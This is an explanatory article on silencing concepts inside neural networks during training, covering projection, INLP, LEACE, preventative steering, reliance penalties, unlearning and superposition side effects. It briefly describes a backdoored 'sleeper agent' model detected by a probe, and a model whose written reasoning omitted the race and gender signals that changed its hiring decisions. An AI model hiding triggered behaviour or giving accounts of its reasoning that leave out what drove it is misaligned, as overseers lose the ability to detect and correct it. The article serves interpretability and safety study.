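# Side effects of silencing internal components of a model during training

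## What it means to silence part of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network does well on a body of examples, but the network can also pick up behaviour that its developers did not want. For example, a chatbot may learn to flatter its users, or a program that screens job applications may learn to favour one sex. One remedy is to find the part of the network that seems responsible for the unwanted behaviour and silence it, which means stopping it from contributing to the output. Developers can do this during or after training, and either way the network may also change in ways they did not intend.

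### Activations, layers and directions

A network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation, and researchers often call a single entry in that list a neuron. Activations change with each input, while the network's weights stay the same.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Each layer computes with attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's stream separately. After layer 10, a token's activation is its starting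 list of numbers plus everything the ten layers have added. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless a layer deletes it, so blocking one layer's contribution does not remove any copy of the same information that an earlier layer wrote.

Single neurons seldom match single concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Much of the work on silencing therefore targets directions. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed arrow of length one in that space. If activations lie further along the arrow when a text is about a woman than when it is about a man, the arrow is a gender direction. There may be other gender directions, and Barez and colleagues caution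 that a direction that controls a behaviour may capture only part of how the model represents it.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means. A researcher averages the activations for inputs with the concept and for inputs without it, subtracts the second average from the first, and scales the result to length one. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained separately to predict from an activation whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the products, and those coefficients also define a direction.

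A probe and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both of which rise by 1 when an applicant is female, and the second also varies widely for unrelated reasons. The difference of means points along the diagonal, (1, 1). A good probe relies mostly on the first number because it is less noisy. Deleting the probe's direction then leaves most of the gender shift in the second number, where a new probe can detect it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove the general version of this and conclude that a probe finds where a concept is easiest to detect, while the difference of means finds how the activation moves when the concept changes. They also tested a range of directions on bird photographs, using a training set in which the background always matched the type of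 bird. Penalising use of the background along the most predictive direction gave only about 61% to 63% accuracy on the hardest group of test images, and accuracy rose quickly as the direction turned toward the difference of means.

Researchers usually report how well a probe or other score detects a concept as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent" model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its input. A difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

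AUROC measures how well an output ranks examples and ignores the output's size, so training can shrink an output without lowering its AUROC. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to stop outputting one feature. In one version, the typical size of the feature's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851, so the output was about as informative as before.

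### One ablation by hand

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. For a neuron or an attention head, this can mean replacing its output with zero. Ablating a direction takes a short calculation. For example, let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

The projection of h onto v, which measures how far h extends along v, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The part of h along v is then 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). Projecting this result onto v gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing remains along v.

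However, both numbers in the activation have changed. A later layer that used only the first number now receives 0.8 instead of 2, regardless of what it used that number for. Large networks are prone to such interference because they store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions overlap.

### Behaviour, reliance and information

Now let h be the activation of a network that scores CVs, let v be its gender direction, and let the score be a weighted sum of the two numbers in h. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 before ablation and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0 after it. A probe could have read gender from the original activation, but the score did not depend on it. With weights of 1 and 0, the score does depend on gender. Each unit along v changes the score by 0.6, and ablation lowers it from 2 to 0.8.

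A developer who silences the gender direction may be targeting the model's behaviour, its reliance on gender, or the information it holds about gender. Behaviour means the decisions the model makes. Reliance is how much an applicant's score would change if only their gender changed. Information is whether gender can still be read from the activations. Fel and colleagues use a CV screener to argue that reliance is often the right target, since a model may represent gender harmlessly as long as its score does not depend on it. Removing the information is also difficult. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that language models infer gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies even when CVs are anonymised.

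Good behaviour on a test is weak evidence about what a model relies on. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a comparison of thirteen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted men and women at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.03 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the same model on race and gender, and it looked fair in their simple set-up. But when they added a description of the company Meta to the prompt, Gemini and two other leading models favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

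Evidence about information is just as easy to over-interpret. A successful probe shows that a concept is present in the activations, but it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Conversely, if deleting the concept doesn't change the output, that doesn't show that the model never used it. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

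### What can follow when a component goes quiet

The behaviour may stop because the concept is merely hidden at the output. Samanta and colleagues studied networks that compress sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. After they trained the networks to suppress one feature, that feature's output had an AUROC of 0.505, no better than guessing. When they restored only the output's bias, a constant added just before the output's cut-off, the AUROC rose to 0.815. Recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained the feature. Because they had frozen the encoder, the compressing half of the network, the information was bound to survive there. The notable result is that restoring one number was enough to expose it.

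When the encoder also trained at full speed, restoring the bias achieved nothing (AUROC 0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. This is much closer to removing the concept, which is what a developer usually wants. More flexible predictors still detected traces of the feature, so whether the concept appears to be gone depends on how thoroughly one tests for it.

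In other cases the behaviour continues. A backup component may take over the silenced one's function, and the developer may wrongly infer that the silenced one never mattered. If training continues, the concept may also move to a part of the representation that the block does not cover (re-encoding). A probe trained before the move can then fail to detect the concept, while a newly trained one detects it easily.

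Silencing a component can also damage an unrelated ability, either alone or alongside any of the effects above. Karvonen and Marks edited the race and gender directions of four finished models and reduced hiring bias to under 1 percentage point in most tests. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Setting the projection to zero, as in the worked example, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks instead moved each projection to the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

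### Why an edit during training is different

Networks learn by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.001 the weight falls by 0.002. Fine-tuning is a usually shorter run of this procedure on a network that has already had its main training.

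Fine-tuning reinforces any change that lowers the loss, whether or not people would approve of it, so it can increase a model's reliance on a concept as easily as reduce it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That training raised the models' preference for female candidates roughly fivefold.

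Editing an activation in a finished network leaves the weights unchanged, so later layers can respond only with computations they have already learned. During training, the same edit also affects every subsequent weight update. Suppose that gender helps predict the hiring decisions in a screener's training data. Blocking the gender direction increases the screener's errors, and the new errors correlate with gender, so any weight change that lets gender information through by an unblocked route will lower the loss. Fel and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-layer linear network, such a route starts to grow at the first step after the block. The weights that wrote the concept along the blocked direction receive no gradient there, so they keep their old values and the original encoding stays intact.

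All of this can happen without any tendency to evade, because training simply adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same process makes silencing during training attractive, because the block can push the screener toward using qualifications if they explain the hiring decisions just as well. Freedom to adapt does not always preserve a concept, since in the networks of Samanta and colleagues it was the trainable encoder that lost the feature.

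### Relearning and resurfacing

A silenced behaviour can also come back when someone later fine-tunes the network for a new purpose. Whether the behaviour has been relearned or has resurfaced depends on the new data. A CV screener that favours men again after further training on decisions that favour men has relearned the behaviour, whereas if the preference returns after training on summarising contracts, it has resurfaced.

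Relearning a lost behaviour is weak evidence that any of it survived, because a network that never had the behaviour could learn it from the same data. Relearning it faster than such a network is better evidence. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied a network that had learned a set of rules for generating sequences and then lost some of them in fine-tuning. When trained on data that contained the lost rules again, the network recovered several of them much faster than a network with random weights learned them, so it had retained something of those rules. After long enough fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared.

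Resurfacing is stronger evidence than relearning that silencing left the behaviour's basis in place, because the new data could not have taught the behaviour. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), for example, erased knowledge could re-emerge after fine-tuning on unrelated material. Papers often use "relearning" for both cases. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) distinguishes them by calling relearning "benign" when the new data does not overlap with what the developer removed.

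*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned models on paragraphs about an erased topic, with direct answers to the test questions removed. It treated a recovery in accuracy as a sign that the knowledge had only been suppressed. That is a reasonable reading, but a paragraph can hint at answers it does not state, so the models may have learned some answers from the fine-tuning.

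## The main ways of silencing a component during training

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient). Some silencing methods edit activations in the forward pass, while others add a term to the loss or overwrite weights. Gradient routing and selective gradient masking instead restrict which weights the backward pass can update. These choices affect what the weights learn and whether anything extra must stay in the network after training.

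### Projecting out a direction

The ablation from the worked example can run throughout fine-tuning. At a chosen layer, every forward pass replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

where h·v is the projection of h onto v. In that example v was (0.6, 0.8), and (2, 1) became (0.8, −0.6).

The backward pass goes through the same projection. Suppose the CV screener's score depends only on the first number, so that its gradient at h′ is (1, 0). The projection removes the part along v, and the layers below receive (0.64, −0.48). The weights that multiply h′ get no gradient along v either, because each weight's gradient is the error times the number it multiplies, and h′ has no component along v. The score's weights, (1, 0), have a component of 0.6 along v, which plain gradient descent leaves unchanged however long the fine-tuning lasts.

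The model's behavior at deployment then depends on whether it already used the concept before this training. Fel and colleagues point out that in a linear score the weight on the concept keeps its initial value, so removing the projection brings that weight back into use. A screener that already relied on gender therefore needs the projection permanently. If it did not, and the developer only feared that new data would teach it to, the projection can be removed after training, at least in the linear case. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Fel and colleagues class with the erasure methods, ablates a concept during fine-tuning.

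### INLP: repeated projection

One projection may leave other directions that predict the concept. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the projection, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project out the direction it uses, train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each round removes one dimension if the concept has two classes. They ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

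For a deep classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues first train the whole network on its task. They then freeze every layer but the last, fit INLP to the last layer's input, insert the resulting projection there and retrain the last layer. The earlier layers therefore cannot adapt to the projection, which stays in the final classifier. INLP can also run while the earlier layers train, as in some of Fel and colleagues' comparisons, but the weights that produce the activations can then change.

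### LEACE: erasure by formula

A formula can replace the search for directions. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. This is because a linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If the average activations match, so do the average outputs, and with the usual convex losses, varying the outputs around a shared average never lowers the average loss. This explains why a single projection that removes the difference between class means can be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that such a projection hid gender about as well as INLP's many rounds.

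LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this comes down to

h′ = h − a(h)δ, with a(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The quantity a(h) estimates how much of the concept an activation contains, giving less weight to noisy numbers.

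In the earlier case, two numbers both rise by 1 when an applicant is female, so δ = (1, 1). If the first number has a variance of 1 within each group, the second has a variance of 9, and the two are uncorrelated, LEACE estimates a(h) as 0.9 times the first number's deviation from average plus 0.1 times the second's. Plain projection gives each deviation a weight of 0.5. When an applicant's second number is 6 above average for unrelated reasons, plain projection subtracts 3 from both numbers, while LEACE subtracts only 0.6. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

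If LEACE runs during training with its statistics held constant, the layers below it receive no gradient along δ, much as with projection. The eraser normally stays in the network, since the later layers have learned from edited activations. To cover a whole model, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which fits and applies an eraser at each layer in turn, using activations already edited at the earlier layers. Fitting every eraser on the unedited model would not work reliably, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. *LEACE* scrubbed only models that had finished training. It suggested adding the procedure to training, but left open whether gradient descent would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

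### What LEACE does not guarantee

The guarantee covers linear prediction on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it does not automatically extend to new data. This matters more during training because every weight update changes the activations, so an eraser fitted earlier gradually goes out of date.

A nonlinear model can still predict the group when the averages are equal. Suppose a number is always +1 or −1 for men and +3 or −3 for women, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are zero, but squaring the number always gives 1 for men and 9 for women. INLP has the same limit. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender from the word embeddings with 85% accuracy.

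Even a linear score can rank the groups well when their averages are equal. If every man scores 0, while 90% of women score 1 and the rest score −9, both averages are zero but the AUROC is 0.9. He and colleagues note that a linear probe trained to the lowest possible loss on the fitting data will still output a constant on that data, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This result follows from the algebra, so a developer who runs this check learns nothing about new data.

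The concept may also remain predictable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is hidden across the whole dataset but detectable among nurses. In some experiments they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. When the concept and the task are correlated, however, He and colleagues prove that removing the concept both overall and within subgroups conflicts with preserving the task. Their medical example is diagnosing a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have the condition, and 10% of those without. Even if the average activation within each diagnosis were the same with or without a tube, the overall averages for the two groups of patients would differ by 0.7 times the gap between the diagnoses. Closing the overall gap as well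 would mean closing the gap between diagnoses, which destroys the linear signal for the task. The variant of LEACE that He and colleagues developed equalises the averages within each diagnosis and leaves the overall gap.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait while the network trains:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to obtain the vector for an "evil" trait. The model answers the same questions under an evil system prompt (a standing instruction) and under a helpful one. A language model judges the answers and keeps the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect, and the vector is the difference between the two average activations. In their formula it keeps its original length, so α = 1 moves an activation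 by the whole average gap. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), vectors that work well for this purpose are typically ones that bring out the trait when added to a model.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at one layer during training. They used a hook, which is a piece of code that edits a layer's output during the forward pass. They tried strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 and removed the vector before evaluating the model. Ordinary steering instead subtracts the vector from a finished model while it generates text.

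Adding a trait's vector v during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning the trait, because the vector already supplies what the model would otherwise learn to produce. Let a be the amount of the trait that the network itself writes along v, starting at 0, and let α be the amount that steering adds. Suppose the fine-tuning data fit best when the total is 3. With a loss of ½(a + α − 3)², the slope for a is a + α − 3. Without steering, the slope starts at −3, and training raises a until it reaches 3. With α = 3, the slope is zero from the start, so a stays at 0, and the trait is absent once the developer removes the vector. With α = 2, training raises a to 1.

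*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as removing the need for the model to shift along that direction. Kaczér and colleagues write that the weights move away from the trait to compensate. In the toy calculation, this happens when the vector is too strong. With α = 4, for example, a falls to −1.

Adding a constant vector does not change the gradient's path, so the model can still learn to write and read along v. The vector protects the model only by reducing the error, and another part of the network may cancel it. Fel and colleagues show this cancellation for a linear score w·h + b on fixed activations. The bias b can fall by α(w·v), which offsets the vector exactly and leaves the best w the same as without steering. If there is no bias and the activations average zero, the vector instead acts like a penalty of ½α²(w·v)². A language model can adjust in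 many more ways than either linear model, so these results don't show how well steering will work in a language model.

### Penalising reliance

A reliance penalty leaves the forward pass alone and changes the loss:

total loss = task loss + λE(ν²)

where ν measures how far the score depends on the concept, E averages over examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fel and colleagues compare several measures, including these two:

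Gradient: ν = ∇s(h)·v

Gradient × input: ν = (∇s(h)·v)(h·v)

∇s(h) lists the slope of the score s with respect to each number in h. For the CV screener with weights (1, 0), the first measure is 0.6. The second is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is how much ablation lowered the score. With weights (0.8, −0.6), both measures are zero. If λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1, one step on the gradient penalty alone moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0.928, −0.096) and lowers reliance from 0.6 to 0.48.

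Because ν contains a slope, differentiating it during training takes a second backward pass. Which layers the resulting gradient reaches depends on the measure. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the part of the network above h consists of such units, the gradient penalty gives no gradient to the layers that produce h, because a small change in h does not alter which units are on. Gradient × input does reach those layers, through the factor h·v, so training can also reduce the penalty by making them write less of the concept into h. A developer who wants the concept to stay readable can treat h·v as a constant in the backward pass.

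The choice of penalty matters less for linear scores on fixed activations. Fel and colleagues prove that both penalties are zero only when w·v = 0, and that they select the same solutions whenever some best-fitting solution ignores the concept. If every best-fitting solution uses the concept, a penalty of finite strength may only reduce the model's reliance on it. They also show that an older method, which penalises the slope of the loss instead of the score, can fail in the linear case. Its penalty vanishes once the model fits its data perfectly, even if the model relies only on the unwanted concept.

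The direction v can go out of date as the network trains. In their bird experiments, Fel and colleagues recomputed it every 100 steps from pictures of 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. A penalty can also apply only in a chosen context. For example, it can make a dog classifier ignore one feature only when another is visible. The penalty changes only the weights, so nothing has to be removed at deployment.

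### Representation misdirection

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a finished model. Representation misdirection does this by pushing the activations on chosen texts, the forget set, towards a target, while holding those on ordinary texts, the retain set, in place. The original version used a random vector as the target. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, use concept vectors in two variants. The ablation variant has the loss

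λ₁E‖h − (h₀ − c(h₀·v)v)‖² + λ₂E‖h − h₀‖²

with the first average over the forget set and the second over the retain set. Here h is the activation of the model in training, h₀ is that of a frozen copy of the original, and c sets how much of the concept to remove. The double bars measure distance, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. In the addition variant, the target for the forget set is h₀ + cv.

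With c = 1 and the numbers used before, a forget-set activation of (2, 1) has the target (0.8, −0.6). Projection would produce the same point, but here training has to change the weights so that they produce it. At the first step h equals h₀, so the gradient at h points along v and the retain term is zero. The retain term grows only as the updates change the activations on ordinary texts. Both terms measure activations at one layer, so the layers above it receive no gradient. The forward pass is unedited, and the developer discards the frozen copy after training.

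Dang and colleagues take v from a logistic probe trained on prompts with and without the concept, so the distinction between probes and differences of means matters here too. They also explain that ablating a random direction is unlikely to unlearn much because such a direction usually overlaps little with the concept direction. In a 4,000-dimensional space, their bound gives at least a 98.6% chance that a random unit vector's projection onto a given concept direction is no larger than 0.05.

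### Zeroing neurons with a mask

The bluntest method removes whole neurons. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, write it as

W′ = W ⊙ Φ

where W holds the weights, Φ is a mask of the same shape with a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. To choose the neurons, they compare each neuron's average activation on words with the concept and on words without it, and rank the neurons by the size of the gap. This amounts to taking the difference of means and picking out its largest entries.

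Lo and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to recognise names in text, zeroed the half of the neurons most associated with place names, and then retrained. Their algorithm zeroes the weights only once and has no step that holds them at zero during retraining. If a neuron's incoming weights are zero but its outgoing weights are not, the incoming weights can still receive a gradient, and in a simple linear neuron they start to grow again. If both sets are zero, neither receives a gradient. Applying a mask that zeroes the weights in every forward pass blocks their gradient regardless of the other weights. The zeroed weights need no extra code at deployment, but they stay at zero through later fine-tuning only if someone keeps applying the mask.

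| Operation | Forward pass in training | Gradient | At deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Subtracts (h·v)v | Nothing along v reaches the layers below | Stays if the model already relied on the concept |
| INLP | Projects out a series of learned directions | Nothing along those directions; in the original procedure only the last layer retrains | Stays |
| LEACE | Subtracts a(h)δ | Nothing along δ reaches the layers below | Normally stays |
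| Preventative steering | Adds αv | Same path, but less error for the trait to correct | Developer removes the vector |
| Gradient penalty | Unchanged | Lowers the score's slope along v; with ReLU units, does not reach the layers that produce h | Only the weights differ |
| Gradient × input penalty | Unchanged | Lowers the slope, and can also lower the amount of the concept in h | Only the weights differ |
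| Representation misdirection (ablation) | Unchanged; a frozen copy supplies targets | Pulls forget-set activations to their ablated values and holds retain-set activations in place | Only the weights differ |
| Neuron mask | Zeroes chosen weights | Blocks updates to them only while the mask applies | Zeros remain in the weights if training held them there |

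## Why removing one direction damages other features

Because of superposition, an edit aimed at one feature also changes others, by an amount that depends on how far their directions overlap.

### Superposition

Suppose an activation of two numbers has to store three features. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here every pair has an overlap of −0.5.

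If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The next layer projects the activation onto each feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU units turn the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers a strength of 0.5 for each instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when most features are absent from most inputs. Samanta and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with showing that such sparse features can share directions while a nonlinear output filters out the interference.

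Deleting the second feature's direction changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.43) when only the first feature is present, so that feature now reads as 0.75. The third feature loses a quarter of its strength in the same way. No linear edit (one that multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix) can remove the second direction without changing at least one of the others. The second direction is minus the sum of the other two, so any linear edit that leaves those two unchanged also leaves the second unchanged. The same holds whenever the remaining features still span the whole space, as they usually do when features far outnumber dimensions.

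### The cost of an overlap

Let u and v be the unit directions of features A and B, with cosine ρ. Then

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s is a unit direction at right angles to v. Ablating v deletes the first term, so A keeps a squared length of 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9 that is 0.19, and A keeps √0.19, or 44%, of its length. A later layer that reads A by projecting onto u gets only 19% of the original value, because what remains of A also points the wrong way.

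An oblique map, which subtracts B along a slant, can delete B and spare A. To do this, it must send v to zero and u to itself, so by the equation above it sends s to u/√(1 − ρ²). This stretches anything along s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.29 when ρ = 0.9. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.9, 0.44), the map turns (x, y) into (2.06y, y), so an unrelated disturbance of (0, 0.1) becomes (0.21, 0.1). Samanta and colleagues prove that no linear map can delete B and spare A with less stretching. They also prove that, when ρ = 0.9, a map that deletes B completely and stretches nothing by more than a factor of 1.5 must move A by at least 35% of its length.

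LEACE is an oblique map. If A and B vary independently and nothing else varies, LEACE removes B without changing A, even when A isn't specified, because its estimate of B excludes variation due to A. With sixteen features in four dimensions, it can't remove one and leave all the others unchanged.

Removing one direction does little damage to most other features, because random directions barely overlap in a high-dimensional space. In 4,000 dimensions, an ablation removes on average about 0.025% of an unrelated feature's squared length. Related features suffer more damage. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a small colour autoencoder, a network that compresses colours and then reconstructs them, with the concept of red tied to a known direction. When they intervened on red, the errors on other colours grew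 with those colours' similarity to red. In one set-up, the error followed the square of the similarity almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). This matches the geometry, since ablation moves a unit-length activation by a distance equal to its similarity to the removed direction, which makes the squared error the square of that similarity. In another set-up, a cubic curve fitted the errors much less closely (R² = 0.37).

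### Features that point in opposite directions

At ρ = −1, B's direction is exactly −u. A linear map that keeps u must also keep −u, so stretching cannot separate the two. A network can still use both directions, with one ReLU output that is active for A when the activation along the axis is positive and another that is active for B when it is negative. The two features interfere only when both are present, because they then partly cancel.

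Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in the autoencoders described earlier, which squeeze sixteen features into four numbers. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the rest, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In 30 of the models they fixed A and B in opposite directions, trained the output half, and then compared several ways of silencing B:

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
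|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Train only the output half to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

The errors are mean squared errors. An output fixed at zero would have an expected error of about 0.041 on A, so after either edit the network reproduced A no better than a constant zero would. Retraining the output half could not have repaired this after the deletion, because the four numbers no longer contained any information about A. A accounted for about a third of the total damage, and the other fourteen features accounted for the rest.

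Suppressing B at the output did no such harm. With the encoder frozen, A's and B's outputs come from separate weights, so training one set does not change the other. But B remains inside the network, and restoring a single bias partly exposes it again.

These models are tiny and artificial. Each has 144 weights and biases, its features are randomly generated numbers, and the experimenters imposed the opposition between A and B. But this opposition can also arise without being imposed. In 1,200 further runs that trained the encoder too, Samanta and colleagues found A and B nearly opposite (a cosine below −0.9) in 5.4% of runs when the two features occurred independently, and in 48.3% when the data never contained both at once. The change to the data also made each feature slightly rarer, so rarity may explain part of the difference. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their results carry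 over to real models, whose features are rarely independent.

Removal can even help the other features if the encoder is free to adapt. When the encoder trained at full speed while a penalty suppressed B, the average error on the other fifteen features fell to 0.0152, compared with 0.0165 in a control without the penalty, because B had been interfering with them. If B leaks into A's output with weight c, and varies independently of A with variance σ², it adds c²σ² to A's error, and gradient descent reduces this error by shrinking c. In a separate test, 5,000 steps of training on the other fifteen outputs alone shrank B's encoder weights from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. When B was always zero in the training inputs, those weights did not change. If B were correlated with the other features, though, it could help predict them, and training might preserve some of it.

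### Why a good detector can be a poor target

In the earlier hiring example, noise shifted the best detector of gender away from the direction to remove. Overlap with another feature has the same effect. Suppose again that A and B have ρ = 0.9, and that nothing else varies. The best detector of B is the direction at right angles to A, because it responds to B but not to A. Deleting that direction leaves A intact, but B keeps only 90% of its length and now points in A's direction, so later layers can no longer distinguish B from a slightly weaker A.

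| Edit at ρ = 0.9 | What remains of B | What remains of A | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B's own direction | Nothing | 44% of its length | None |
| Delete the best detector of B | 90% of its length, along A | All | None |
| Oblique map | Nothing | All | 2.29 times |

Fel and colleagues show that if a concept moves the activations along v, its best linear detector points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The two directions are the same for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

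A reliance penalty has the same problem. In the hiring example, both numbers are 1 higher for a female applicant, and the best detector points along (0.9, 0.1). A screener with weights (0.1, −0.9) incurs no penalty because its reliance along the detector is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Its score still drops by 0.8 when an applicant's gender changes from male to female. A penalty along the difference of means, (1, 1), would be nonzero for this screener.

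In their bird experiments, Fel and colleagues also compared the difference of means with a logistic probe, a common linear probe, both fitted on the same balanced images. They used a frozen image model, DINOv2, and a gradient × input penalty. They did not project anything out, so the result concerns the choice of direction, not damage from ablation. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the probe, for both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Directions tilted somewhat further toward the activations' main axis of variation did about as well as the difference of means, and one improved the nonlinear classifier by about 1.5 points. Tilting even further lowered accuracy because the penalty began to restrict variation unrelated to the background.

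The difference of means has its own weakness because it can include features other than the one the developer wants to remove. If every waterbird in the sample is on water, the difference between the two averages includes the bird as well as the background, so removing it damages the ability the developer wants to keep. Fel and colleagues avoided this by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. A developer who wants to isolate harmfulness in a language model can't change one thing at a time as easily.

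### Does nonlinear erasure always have a cost?

The edits discussed so far are linear. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that more flexible edits cannot, in general, separate the features that linear edits fail to separate. The version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, keeps the conclusion that harmful concepts can be erased without loss in linear settings but not in the general nonlinear setting.

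The 2025 version states this as a theorem. It covers any function r that edits an activation h so that r(h) is statistically independent of the harmfulness label, which means no predictor can recover the label from r(h). If distortion is measured as the average of ‖r(h) − h‖², every such r distorts the activations more than replacing them all with their overall average would. Because that replacement destroys all the information in the activations, Yang and colleagues conclude that no edit can erase harmful concepts perfectly while preserving benign information.

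As stated, the theorem is false. Let an activation be (a, z), where a is a benign feature, z is the harmfulness label, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Replacing z with 0 gives (a, 0), which is independent of the label and leaves a unchanged. Its distortion is 1, while replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), has a distortion of 2. The error in the proof is treating r(h) as a constant once the label is known. Independence only requires r(h) to have the same distribution for every label, so r(h) can still vary with everything else in h within each label.

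The contrast between linear and nonlinear settings is also misleading because the linear result requires only zero covariance between the activations and the label, which prevents linear predictors from recovering the label, while the nonlinear result requires full independence. A developer who wants full independence faces the harder problem even if the edit itself is linear.

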